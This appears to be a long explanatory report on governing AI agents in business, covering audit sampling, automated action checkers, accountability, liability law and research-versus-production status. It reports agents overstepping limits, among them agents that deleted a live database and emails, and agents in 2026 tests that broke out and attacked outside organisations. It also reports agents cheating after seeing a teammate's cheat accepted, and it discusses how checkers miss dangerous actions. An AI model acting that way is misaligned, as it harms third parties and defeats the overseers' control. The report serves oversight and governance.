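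The log also has to cover actions that never reached a checker, which make up 93% of the total in OpenAI's illustration. An agent can make a serious mistake inside the limits as well as outside them.

With complete records, a company can test a new rule before using it. Yang and colleagues recorded each proposed action together with the checker's decision, so they could change the rules and resubmit the actions to the checker without carrying them out. The head of accounts payable could do the same with last month's payments to see how many would have been held under a lower limit.

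The agent must not be able to alter its own log. Claude Code's checker by default blocks attempts to write to session records, but a checker can miss one. It is safer to store the log on a system that the agent has no credentials to change.

### Random and risk-weighted samples

In a random sample, every run has the same chance of selection, so the share of faulty runs in the sample is a fair estimate of the share overall. Random sampling can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. However, the auditor spends most of the time on runs with nothing wrong.

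A risk-weighted sample contains more of the runs that seem likely to be faulty or costly. In the earlier invoice example, a rule picked out 300 of 10,000 matches, and those 300 contained 10 of the 12 wrong ones. A random sample of 300 would contain a wrong match only about one time in three. But an auditor who looked only at the flagged matches would miss the other two wrong ones and badly overestimate how often the agent fails, because 3.3% of flagged matches were wrong, compared with 0.12% of all matches.

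Anthropic's August announcement includes an audit of this selective kind. The company had a model grade coding sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, rating how much harm each session did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures do not show how common harm is in ordinary sessions, because the sample contains only flagged ones. The comparison may also be unfair if people use auto mode for different kinds of work.

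A company can combine the two kinds of sample if it records each run's chance of selection. Each fault then counts as 1 divided by that chance:

estimated number of faults = Σ 1/πᵢ

where πᵢ is the chance of selecting the *i*-th faulty run in the sample. Suppose the auditor checks 100 of the 300 flagged matches and 200 of the 9,700 others, choosing at random within each group. A fault among the flagged matches counts as 3 (300 ÷ 100), and a fault among the others counts as 48.5 (9,700 ÷ 200). If the auditor finds three faults among the flagged matches and none among the others, the estimate is nine faults in all.

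That estimate is uncertain, because even if 200 of the 9,700 matches are checked and found correct, about 145 of the others could still be wrong. Auditors should therefore reserve part of their time for runs that look ordinary. They should select these runs after they have finished, so that nobody can take extra care with the ones to be audited.

### How many runs to audit

If a fault affects a share *q* of runs, a random sample of *n* runs contains at least one faulty run with probability

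1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 1% of runs, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, which is 298.1, so the company needs 299 runs. Rarer faults need much larger samples:

| Share of runs with the fault | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If *n* audited runs contain no failures, the same formula gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*. For 300 runs, this is just under 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that. If one of the 300 is faulty, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

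Auditing 299 runs at five minutes each takes about 25 hours. A company that audits every fortnight, as Dayos does, could spread the work over 12 weeks by auditing 50 runs each time.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor notices only half of them, the limit after 300 apparently clean runs is about 2%, and the company needs to audit 598 runs to have a 95% chance of noticing a fault that affects 1% of runs.

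The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. If these were 720 independent cases, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. But the test repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, and repeats of one scenario tend to have the same result. Counting only the scenarios gives a limit of about 4% for new ones of the same kind. Likewise, 300 invoices from one supplier may reveal little about invoices from other suppliers. A sample should cover different suppliers and days, and the company has to start counting again when the model or rules change.

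Random audits are a poor way to find rare but serious failures. The invented company expects 9 in every 10,000 changes of bank details to be false. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of these in its audits, it would need to check 3,328 changes. At 50 a month, that would take more than five years, by which time the money would be gone.

The company should audit the checker too. A sample of blocked actions shows how often it stops legitimate work, but finding the dangerous actions it approves takes longer. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker misses 17% of these, an auditor would have to read about 17,500 approved actions for a 95% chance of including one miss. The company can estimate the miss rate much sooner by planting invented dangerous requests, as it does to test its clerks.

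### The objection that no person decided

One objection to automated review is that it removes the human judgement that made an approval worth having. A clerk who approves a payment has looked at it and can explain the decision. If an automated checker approves the payment instead, no person has looked at it or can explain the decision, a supplier who complains cannot ask the checker to reconsider, and the model faces no consequences if it is wrong.

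When review is automated, people still make decisions, but they do so before and after the run. They set the rules and choose which actions need a person's approval, then audit the outcomes. Someone who writes a payment rule can spend an hour considering its effects, and the rule then applies to thousands of payments. Approving each action is also less of a decision than it seems if the approver has stopped reading the requests.

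The reply is convincing only if people have made these choices. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, most of the harmful approvals involved limits that nobody had written down, and stating the limits prevented most of those approvals. A company that switches on a checker with its standard settings leaves many of the rules to the vendor. Claude Code's default list of blocked actions is long, but it was written for software development in general and includes nothing about a particular company's suppliers or payment limits.

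Companies can add such limits. Anthropic's configuration guide explains that an organisation can specify which systems the checker should trust, and that rules to block an action or ask a person apply before the checker does. The company can therefore keep human approval for the actions it cares about most. It also needs to name the people responsible for the rules, since no person clicks "approve" on the actions the checker allows.

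Some actions should be left to a person even when the rules are good, because rules cover only the situations that someone foresaw, and audits find mistakes after they happen. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's checker does not guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions.

For the invented company, automated review is reasonable for matching and small payments, where staff can correct most mistakes later. The head of accounts payable would approve the rules and read the audit results. Changes of bank details would still go to the clerk.

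## Who is accountable when a workflow does harm

The invented company can make its head of accounts payable the owner of the invoice workflow by entering their name in a register. But this does little for a supplier whose payment went to a thief unless the owner can find out what went wrong and stop it from happening again.

### What makes accountability real

A named person can answer for a workflow if they know what it does, have the authority and time to change or stop it, and have records that explain what it did. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), written after a three-day workshop with 30 experts, similarly argues that overseers need the power to intervene, access to relevant information, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating problems, handling complaints and repairing harm. Agents make all of this harder, partly because another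 company may hold the logs.

The company can test whether the agent's owner meets these conditions. It can ask the owner to list, without the engineers' help, what the agent can do and which actions need no approval. It can also ask whether the owner could switch the agent off on a Friday evening, even though this would make some invoices late. If only the finance director can permit that, the finance director is accountable for leaving the agent on.

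Companies easily overlook how much time it takes to own a workflow. Suppose an owner needs three hours a month per workflow to read audit results, approve changes to the rules and talk to the reviewers. A manager who owns 20 workflows would need 60 hours a month, more than a third of a full-time job.

The records should cover management decisions as well as the agent's actions. A log shows that a clerk approved a payment, but it usually doesn't show who set the clerk's workload or turned down a request for more staff. However, Jenkins and colleagues point out that logs kept for accountability can become a form of surveillance. A record of how long a clerk spends on each request can reveal an excessive workload, but a manager could also use it to rush careful clerks. Jenkins and colleagues suggest restricting who can see such records and setting rules for how long to keep them.

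### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. He relied on the ordinary idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it well enough to deserve the blame, and the machine cannot be blamed either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover all the harm they do.

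Most of today's agents run on models that do not change during use. The argument still partly applies to them, because their behaviour depends on the emails, documents and notes they happen to read.

One reply is that people can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing each instance. The company can know that some forged email will probably mislead its agent, even though it cannot know which one. Whoever gives the agent power over bank details is therefore responsible for taking that risk. In a related argument from 2018, the philosopher Sven Nyholm describes people and automated systems as collaborators. He argues that because the people set the goals, supervise the work and can stop it, they remain responsible, much as someone in charge of a team does.

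A second reply is that the law can make an organisation pay for harm without finding that anyone deserved blame. Employers, for example, are generally liable for the mistakes their staff make at work. This compensates the victim, but responsibility serves other purposes too. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into gaps in blame, explanations to the people affected, answerability to the public, and people's sense of duty to prevent harm. Paying the supplier would leave most of these gaps open.

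The replies work well for ordinary agent workflows, where the main kinds of failure are known. A gap in blame may remain when a carefully tested agent does something no competent person would have expected. Even then, the company can name someone who must explain the event, compensate the victim and change the workflow. Many apparent gaps arise because nobody assigned those duties.

### The moral crumple zone

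The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different injustice in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took much of the blame for misjudging the state of the plant, although the panel had contributed to their mistake.

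A clerk who approves an agent's actions is in a similar position. The company can point to the approval as proof that a person was in control, even if the clerk had too little time or information to refuse. An owner can be in the same position. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored article about a round table of risk and AI managers in June 2026, reports a concern that firms which force accountability onto a single owner often choose someone least able to control the outcome. This is only informed opinion, as the participants are unnamed and the event was held with the technology company Cisco.

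An objection to Elish's idea is that the nearest person is sometimes really at fault. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

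The case shows that several parties can be responsible for one accident. Excusing every reviewer would be wrong, partly because people tend to check more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. But the employer shares responsibility when it knew that attention fades and did little about it. The sensible rule is to match responsibility to control. Jarmak likewise advises assigning responsibility for coding agents only where control exists.

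### Dividing the duties

The table below adapts the division of duties in IMDA's framework to the invented company. It includes the owner and reviewers from the PwC case, and an outside supplier.

| Role | In the invented company | Main duties | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who accepts the risk | Finance director | Sets goals, permitted uses and the limit on losses; decides how problems reach senior managers | Honest estimates of losses and regular audit results |
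| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Confirms that the use is suitable; approves the rules; makes sure that review works | Authority to stop the agent, and enough staff |
| Builder | Software and security teams | Design, test and monitor the agent; introduce it in stages; control changes to the model and tools | Time to test, and the power to delay a launch |
| Reviewer | Clerk | Decides on held actions after checking the evidence | Time, information, expertise and freedom to refuse |
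| User | Buyers who rely on the agent's payment records | Complete training, follow the rules and report faults | A clear account of what the agent does, and somewhere to report problems |
| Outside supplier | Vendor of the agent software | Meets the contract's terms on security, performance and changes | Prompt fault reports from the company |

One person can hold more than one role. At PwC, the employees who ask for a draft also review it. PwC's technical team handles model changes through a standard process, so users don't have to notice updates and work out their effects. A small company may have one person as both executive and owner, but it should avoid having builders approve their own work.

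The company also has to decide who designs the review. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide to human intervention under European data protection law, distinguishes the "designers" who plan how people will intervene from the "assessors" who intervene. If the clerk's screen leaves out a fact needed for the decision, the designer has made a mistake. In the invoice workflow, the software team designs the screen and the owner approves it.

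### Tracing a wrong payment

Suppose a thief poses as a supplier and emails the company new bank details. An AI agent prepares the change, a clerk approves it, and the company pays the thief $200,000. A month later, the real supplier asks for its money. Investigators can start with the approval and work backwards, asking what each person knew, what they could have done and whether that would have stopped the payment.

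The clerk did not telephone the supplier. The number of invoices had doubled since the spring with no extra staff, which left seven and a half minutes for each change of bank details. The screen also did not show the telephone number in the supplier's contract. The clerk could have refused to approve the change, but under the department's targets every delayed request counted against the clerk.

The software team had the telephone number on file but never added it to the screen, and had tested only with honest requests. The vendor of the agent software had recently released an update that switched off a warning about misspelt email addresses, and the contract did not require it to tell customers. Two weeks earlier, a buyer had noticed an email from the misspelt address, but nobody had told the buyers where to report such things.

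The head of accounts payable knew that the clerk was skipping telephone calls and had twice asked for more staff. The head could still have held all changes of bank details until someone had time to check them, but did not. The finance director had refused the extra 37.5 hours a month, which would have cost $1,500 at $40 an hour. The director had also accepted the risk in writing on the assumption that the clerk would make a telephone call for every change, which was no longer happening.

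In this version, the finance director and the head of accounts payable bear most of the responsibility. Both knew about the shortage and had the power to act on it. The software team and the vendor share some of the blame because each removed or left out something that would have helped the clerk. The buyer bears very little.

The clerk bears much more of the blame if they had 15 minutes, the right telephone number and no pressure to hurry, but approved the request without reading it. The log entry would be identical in both cases, so the company cannot assign blame by looking up who clicked "approve".

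The company will usually still owe the supplier the money, although a court may consider whether the supplier's own carelessness helped the thief. How the company treats its staff is a separate decision. Punishing the clerk would not fix the short reviews, the incomplete screen or the missing warning, so another fraud could succeed in the same way.

### What a contract with a supplier can do

A company that buys an agent depends on people it does not manage. IMDA advises the company to settle in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. The company should also ask the vendor what the agent can do and how it stores and uses data. Useful features include access keys limited to particular tasks, a separate identity for each agent and logs of every tool call. If the vendor cannot provide these, the company can look for another product, build its own or keep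 the agent away from sensitive data.

The law firm DLA Piper's article *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) suggests questions to settle before signing a contract. Can the buyer reconstruct how the system reached a decision? Do the records include people's reasons for overruling it? Who can pause the system, and how quickly? How will updates affect the reviewers' training? In the example, a clause requiring notice of changes to security warnings would have helped if someone at the company had read the notice.

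DLA Piper also warns buyers not to rely solely on the vendor's documents. The vendor can supply a good approval screen, but the buyer decides who uses it, how long they have and how managers measure their productivity.

A contract can shift some of the cost of a failure to the vendor, but usually only up to a cap. If the vendor charges $30,000 a year and the contract caps its liability at one year's fees, the company bears at least $170,000 of the $200,000 loss. The cap also doesn't reduce what the company owes the real supplier, because the supplier never signed that contract.

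Software makers may also be liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Jenkins and colleagues note that it treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable without fault. The directive is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, so the invented company could not use it to recover the payment.

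### Calling agents "employees"

Some companies describe agents as digital employees. At the round table in June, one participant asked whether a firm should treat an agent as a "digital person" that it onboards, gives permissions to, monitors and assigns to an owner. The comparison can help with administration, because companies already have procedures for giving new staff limited access, reviewing their work and closing their accounts when they leave. They manage many agents less carefully.

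Comparing an agent to an employee is much less helpful when something goes wrong. An employee has training and judgement, can object to a bad instruction and may lose their job over serious misconduct, while an agent has instructions, permissions and logs. A manager who says "the digital employee made a mistake" is blaming something that cannot reliably explain itself, compensate anyone or feel the consequences. The phrase also draws attention away from the people who chose the agent's permissions and approved its rules.

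The word may also mislead reviewers. IMDA warns that human-like design can influence the people who oversee an agent. A clerk might trust "Sam from accounts" more than "a program that matches invoices", although both could describe the same software.

Calling an agent an employee would not help a company escape liability, since employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work. Calling the agent software and naming the person who owns it is clearer.

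### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts and regulators usually look first to the organisation, whoever is named in its register. The best-known decision about a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. But the airline's web page on bereavement travel ruled out applications after the journey, and the airline refused a refund.

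Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

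The tribunal clearly rejected the idea that software can be held responsible, but its ruling has limited legal weight. Other courts need not follow a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada defended the case poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it tried to rely on. The claim also depended on negligence, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company with good evidence of testing and monitoring might therefore have a better defence.

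The decision does not require companies to have a human reviewer, and nobody had reviewed the chatbot's reply. If a company's reviewers approved replies by reflex, their approval would be poor evidence of reasonable care. It could even strengthen the customer's case by showing that the company saw a need for checks but failed to make them work.

### California's AB 316

California has written a similar principle into law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It covers both the vendor that builds an agent and the company that uses it.

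The law removes only one defence. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. Matthias's problem could therefore still arise in court as an argument about foreseeability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame to systems that behave unpredictably.

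That argument should become harder to make as more incidents become public. After the deletion of PocketOS's database, for example, a company that gives a coding agent full access to live data would struggle to claim that nobody could have expected a deletion.

AB 316 requires nothing of human reviewers, so a reviewer who approves requests without thinking neither complies with it nor violates it. The approval could still matter as evidence. A company might use it to argue that it took care, and the person harmed might respond with a log showing that the reviewer spent three seconds on each request. The company might also try to blame the reviewer, but that would help little if the company is itself liable for its employees' negligence.

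### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit, insurance and law enforcement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since July, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

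An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants probably is. Organisations using either must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The amending regulation introduced this duty to replace a stricter one, which required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* is mainly about design. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias.

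Awareness alone may not change much, since people can know about automation bias and still succumb to it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effects of the AI Act's awareness requirement and questions whether awareness is enough.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious enough risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

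An organisation would probably breach Article 26 if it gave a reviewer so much work that they approved by reflex, since "necessary support" almost certainly includes enough time to do the job. The case is less clear when a trained reviewer with enough time and authority stops paying attention. Article 26 regulates whom the organisation appoints and what help they get, but sets no minimum detection rate. A regulator could still argue that the organisation failed in its duty to provide effective oversight if it knew about the inattention and did nothing.

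Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it, and approving it without checking would not count. There are some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Once the amended Act's high-risk rules apply, a company that develops a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the developer needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

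### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and its test of human involvement is the hardest to pass by approving decisions without considering them. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application can. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the organisation must then normally offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision.

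A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every decision. DLA Piper explains that European regulators require this involvement to be meaningful, with a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the outcome. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) recommends in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence be examined. A clerk with full authority to refuse would still fail on diligence if they approved everything without reading it.

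The leading case on what counts as an automated decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank used the score when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, but the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

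As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the court relied on a finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic. The court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants could lose the right to get this information from the agency that had calculated the score.

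The ruling matters for agents because it is based on what determines the outcome in practice. Suppose an agent ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. Even if the recruiter chooses carefully among those 20, the agent has in effect rejected the other 480. X0PA, a recruitment software company described in IMDA's framework, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection and trains them to recognise unusual careers that its agents may misread. That training would help the applicants only if the recruiter looked beyond the top of the list.

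The court did not say how long a reviewer must spend or how often they must disagree, and the case concerned two separate organisations. The ruling does not ban following good advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU's own institutions, gives more practical guidance. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists as a myth that human supervision means a decision is not automated, and recommends that reviewers be able to act without fear of repercussions. A later checklist, EDPS (2026), calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high. It is addressed to EU institutions, but DLA Piper considers it useful for companies as well.

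Regulators are still working out how these rules apply to agents. The French data protection authority published a note on the subject in July 2026, but Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* describes it as exploratory, with no definitive expectations.

Under the GDPR, a decision that a reviewer approves by reflex would therefore still count as automated. The organisation would need to rely on one of the exceptions or change the way it reviews. To show that its reviewers take a real part in decisions, it could record what evidence they open and why they disagree with the agent. DLA Piper notes that a low rate of disagreement proves little by itself. The organisation could therefore also plant a few wrong recommendations to check whether reviewers catch them, with safeguards so that no applicant is affected.

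## When an agent system should be treated as research and not as production

A named owner can answer for a workflow only if someone can tell them how it is likely to behave. With a new agent system, perhaps nobody knows yet, not even its builders. One response is to run the system as an experiment that nobody depends on until there is evidence of how it behaves.

### How research differs from production

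The same software can be research in one company and production in another, depending on why the company runs it, who relies on its output and what evidence exists.

| | Research | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To answer a question, such as how often the agent matches an invoice to the wrong order | To get the work done |
| Who depends on the output | Only the people running the experiment | Customers, staff, suppliers or other systems |
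| Evidence | Too little to estimate how often the system fails | Enough for the owner to accept the remaining risk |

Dependence is the easiest of these to check. The company can ask what would happen if the agent stopped tomorrow, or if everything it produced last week were wrong. If suppliers would go unpaid, the system is in production, even if the company calls it research in the project plan.

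Systems can drift from research into production without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose the invented company tries out its invoice agent while clerks still match every invoice themselves. After two months a clerk leaves, and the others start copying the agent's matches to save time. The company now depends on the agent but knows no more about it than before.

### The argument for waiting

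The argument for keeping new agent systems out of production has three steps:

1. Tests of the separate parts cannot predict how a new agent system will behave.
2. Nobody can therefore vouch for the system.
3. Nobody should therefore depend on it yet.

The claim about testing parts is well supported. IMDA warns that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several agents work together, which can cause behaviour nobody could predict by testing each agent individually. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A company that had tested only single agents would have badly underestimated the problem.

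But the company can also test the whole workflow, for example by running it on thousands of old invoices. This can put an upper limit on the failure rate for cases like the ones tested, though it will not cover every situation.

Someone can vouch for a system without fully understanding it. Doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have measured their effects. Similarly, the head of accounts payable could vouch for a measured error rate without being able to explain why the model makes mistakes.

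How much evidence a company needs before relying on an agent depends on how much harm a failure could do. If an agent sorts emails into folders and a mistake wastes two minutes of someone's time, the company can reasonably rely on it with very little evidence. The case for treating an agent as research until there is more evidence is much stronger if it changes bank details. A defensible rule is that people should depend on an agent only as far as the evidence and their ability to recover from its mistakes allow.

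### Who makes the argument and who disagrees

Some makers of agent software say their own products are not meant for production. OpenAI released Swarm, a toolkit for coordinating several agents, in 2024 and described it in the documentation as experimental and not intended for production. The next year, OpenAI replaced it with a toolkit that it called production-ready. Microsoft gives a similar warning about AutoGen Studio, a program for prototyping teams of agents, and tells developers to add their own security features to anything they deploy. These warnings are mostly about missing security and support, which makes them weaker evidence that agents in general are too unpredictable to use.

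Patrick Debois, a software engineer, accepts much of the argument but rejects its conclusion. In *Trust, Accountability and AI Coding Swarms*, a post on his blog jedi.be, he asks who is accountable when agents write 44,000 lines of code that no person has read. He argues that adding models to check the first one does not solve the problem, because someone then has to vouch for the checkers. He draws on Mark Burgess, who holds that trust comes from a history of kept promises and that no agent can make a promise on another's behalf.

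Debois considers the likelihood of failure "basically unknowable" for agents, so he would control the impact instead. He would give agents full autonomy where a mistake does little harm, but require human approval of their actions and gradual release of changes where a mistake could do a lot of harm. IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously, because organisations cannot anticipate every risk.

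Debois probably goes too far on both points. Companies can measure how often an agent fails at a particular task, and automated checkers do stop many dangerous actions, though someone has to test the checkers too. Impact can also be hard to judge in advance. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, which would have looked low-impact, when it deleted the live database.

Both sides would keep an untested agent away from bank details. They disagree mainly about work where mistakes seem unlikely to do much harm. For that work, Debois has the better case, provided the company has checked what else the agent can access.

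### Singapore's advice on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's emails, is an experiment that many people adopted very quickly. Peter Steinberger created it as a hobby project and relied heavily on AI to write the code. After its release in November 2025, it and programs derived from it became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, according to a report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

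IMDA's case study *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (14 May 2026) calls OpenClaw "an experimental system" that had not undergone extensive security testing before its release. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to it, over 100 of them rated high and over 10 critical. This suggests that many vulnerabilities were still undiscovered when people started using the program. The count does not show how dangerous the current version is, because developers had fixed many of these vulnerabilities and popular software attracts more people looking for faults.

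By default, OpenClaw can open any file that the person who installed it can open. It may also accept instructions from anyone in a shared chat channel. IMDA therefore advises organisations to keep the open-source version away from sensitive data, core production systems and systems that must be highly reliable. IMDA expects different safeguards for personal or developer experiments, internal company use and customer-facing use.

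Much of the advice would suit any experiment with an agent. The organisation should run OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud machine, give it its own accounts and decide before the tests what would count as a pass. Testers should attempt forbidden actions to check that the limits work. The organisation should avoid leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods, or restrict how long it runs. If the agent behaves strangely, staff should rebuild its environment from a clean copy, because an attacker's instructions can remain in the agent's memory after a restart.

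The case study does not advise companies against using autonomous agents. It draws on the experience of organisations such as GovTech, Grab and Microsoft, but gives no figures for how well the precautions work. More secure versions of OpenClaw have since appeared. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, tells organisations to verify for themselves whether these versions meet their needs.

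### What research status demands

Treating a system as research should add duties. The table shows what these could be for the invoice agent.

| Requirement | In the invoice workflow |
|---|---|
| A question | How often does the agent choose the wrong order, and does it ever change bank details without confirmation? |
| Isolation | A copy of the company's systems with a dummy payment service and no live passwords |
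| No live customer data | Invented suppliers, and old invoices with the names and account numbers replaced |
| A budget | $15,000 for the model and 100 hours of staff time |
| An end date | Eight weeks from the start, when the agent's access expires |
| A responsible investigator | A named engineer who can stop the tests and gains nothing from a launch |
| A written result | What the team tested, what failed and whether the agent passed |

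The end date helps prevent the drift into production described earlier. If the team wants more time, it has to explain what it still needs to find out.

The *EU AI Act* (2024) provides a model for an experiment plan. It defines a "real-world testing plan" as a document that sets out a test's objectives, method, location, participants, duration, monitoring and organisation. An internal experiment may not legally need such a plan, but the same headings would be useful.

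The written result has to include failed attempts. Suppose an agent fails seriously in 1% of runs, and the test requires 300 runs without a serious failure. The agent would pass by luck about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the team runs the test ten times, making small changes in between that do not help, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40%. A manager who saw only the successful test would think the agent much safer than it is.

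### Research as an excuse for weak oversight

A team could call its workflow a pilot to avoid inconvenient approval rules. Research can also harm outsiders, as several AI companies found in 2026.

In July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI's report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the attack to an "internal-only research model" (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Google model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test after guessing login details that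 it treated as part of the exercise.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for information. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The Commission says it has so far only requested information and is assessing the replies.

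It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts AI that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act has no explicit rule for an agent that leaves a closed test by itself.

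The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess this case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered such incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

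Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the EU AI Act was designed as a product law, and its duties depend on concepts such as "placing on the market". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) offers a possible reading in which the Act would cover a system used inside the company that developed it, unless the system's sole purpose was scientific research. On that reading, tests before internal use would probably fall outside the Act.

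The duty to report incidents has similar gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may not have to be reported. *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (The Next Web) notes that the relevant duties begin when a model is placed on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was never released.

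The objection is therefore serious. If the exemption is read broadly, labelling a system "research" removes legal duties when people know least about it. A company can reduce the problem internally by requiring everything in the table above before it accepts the label, and by having someone outside the team test the isolation.

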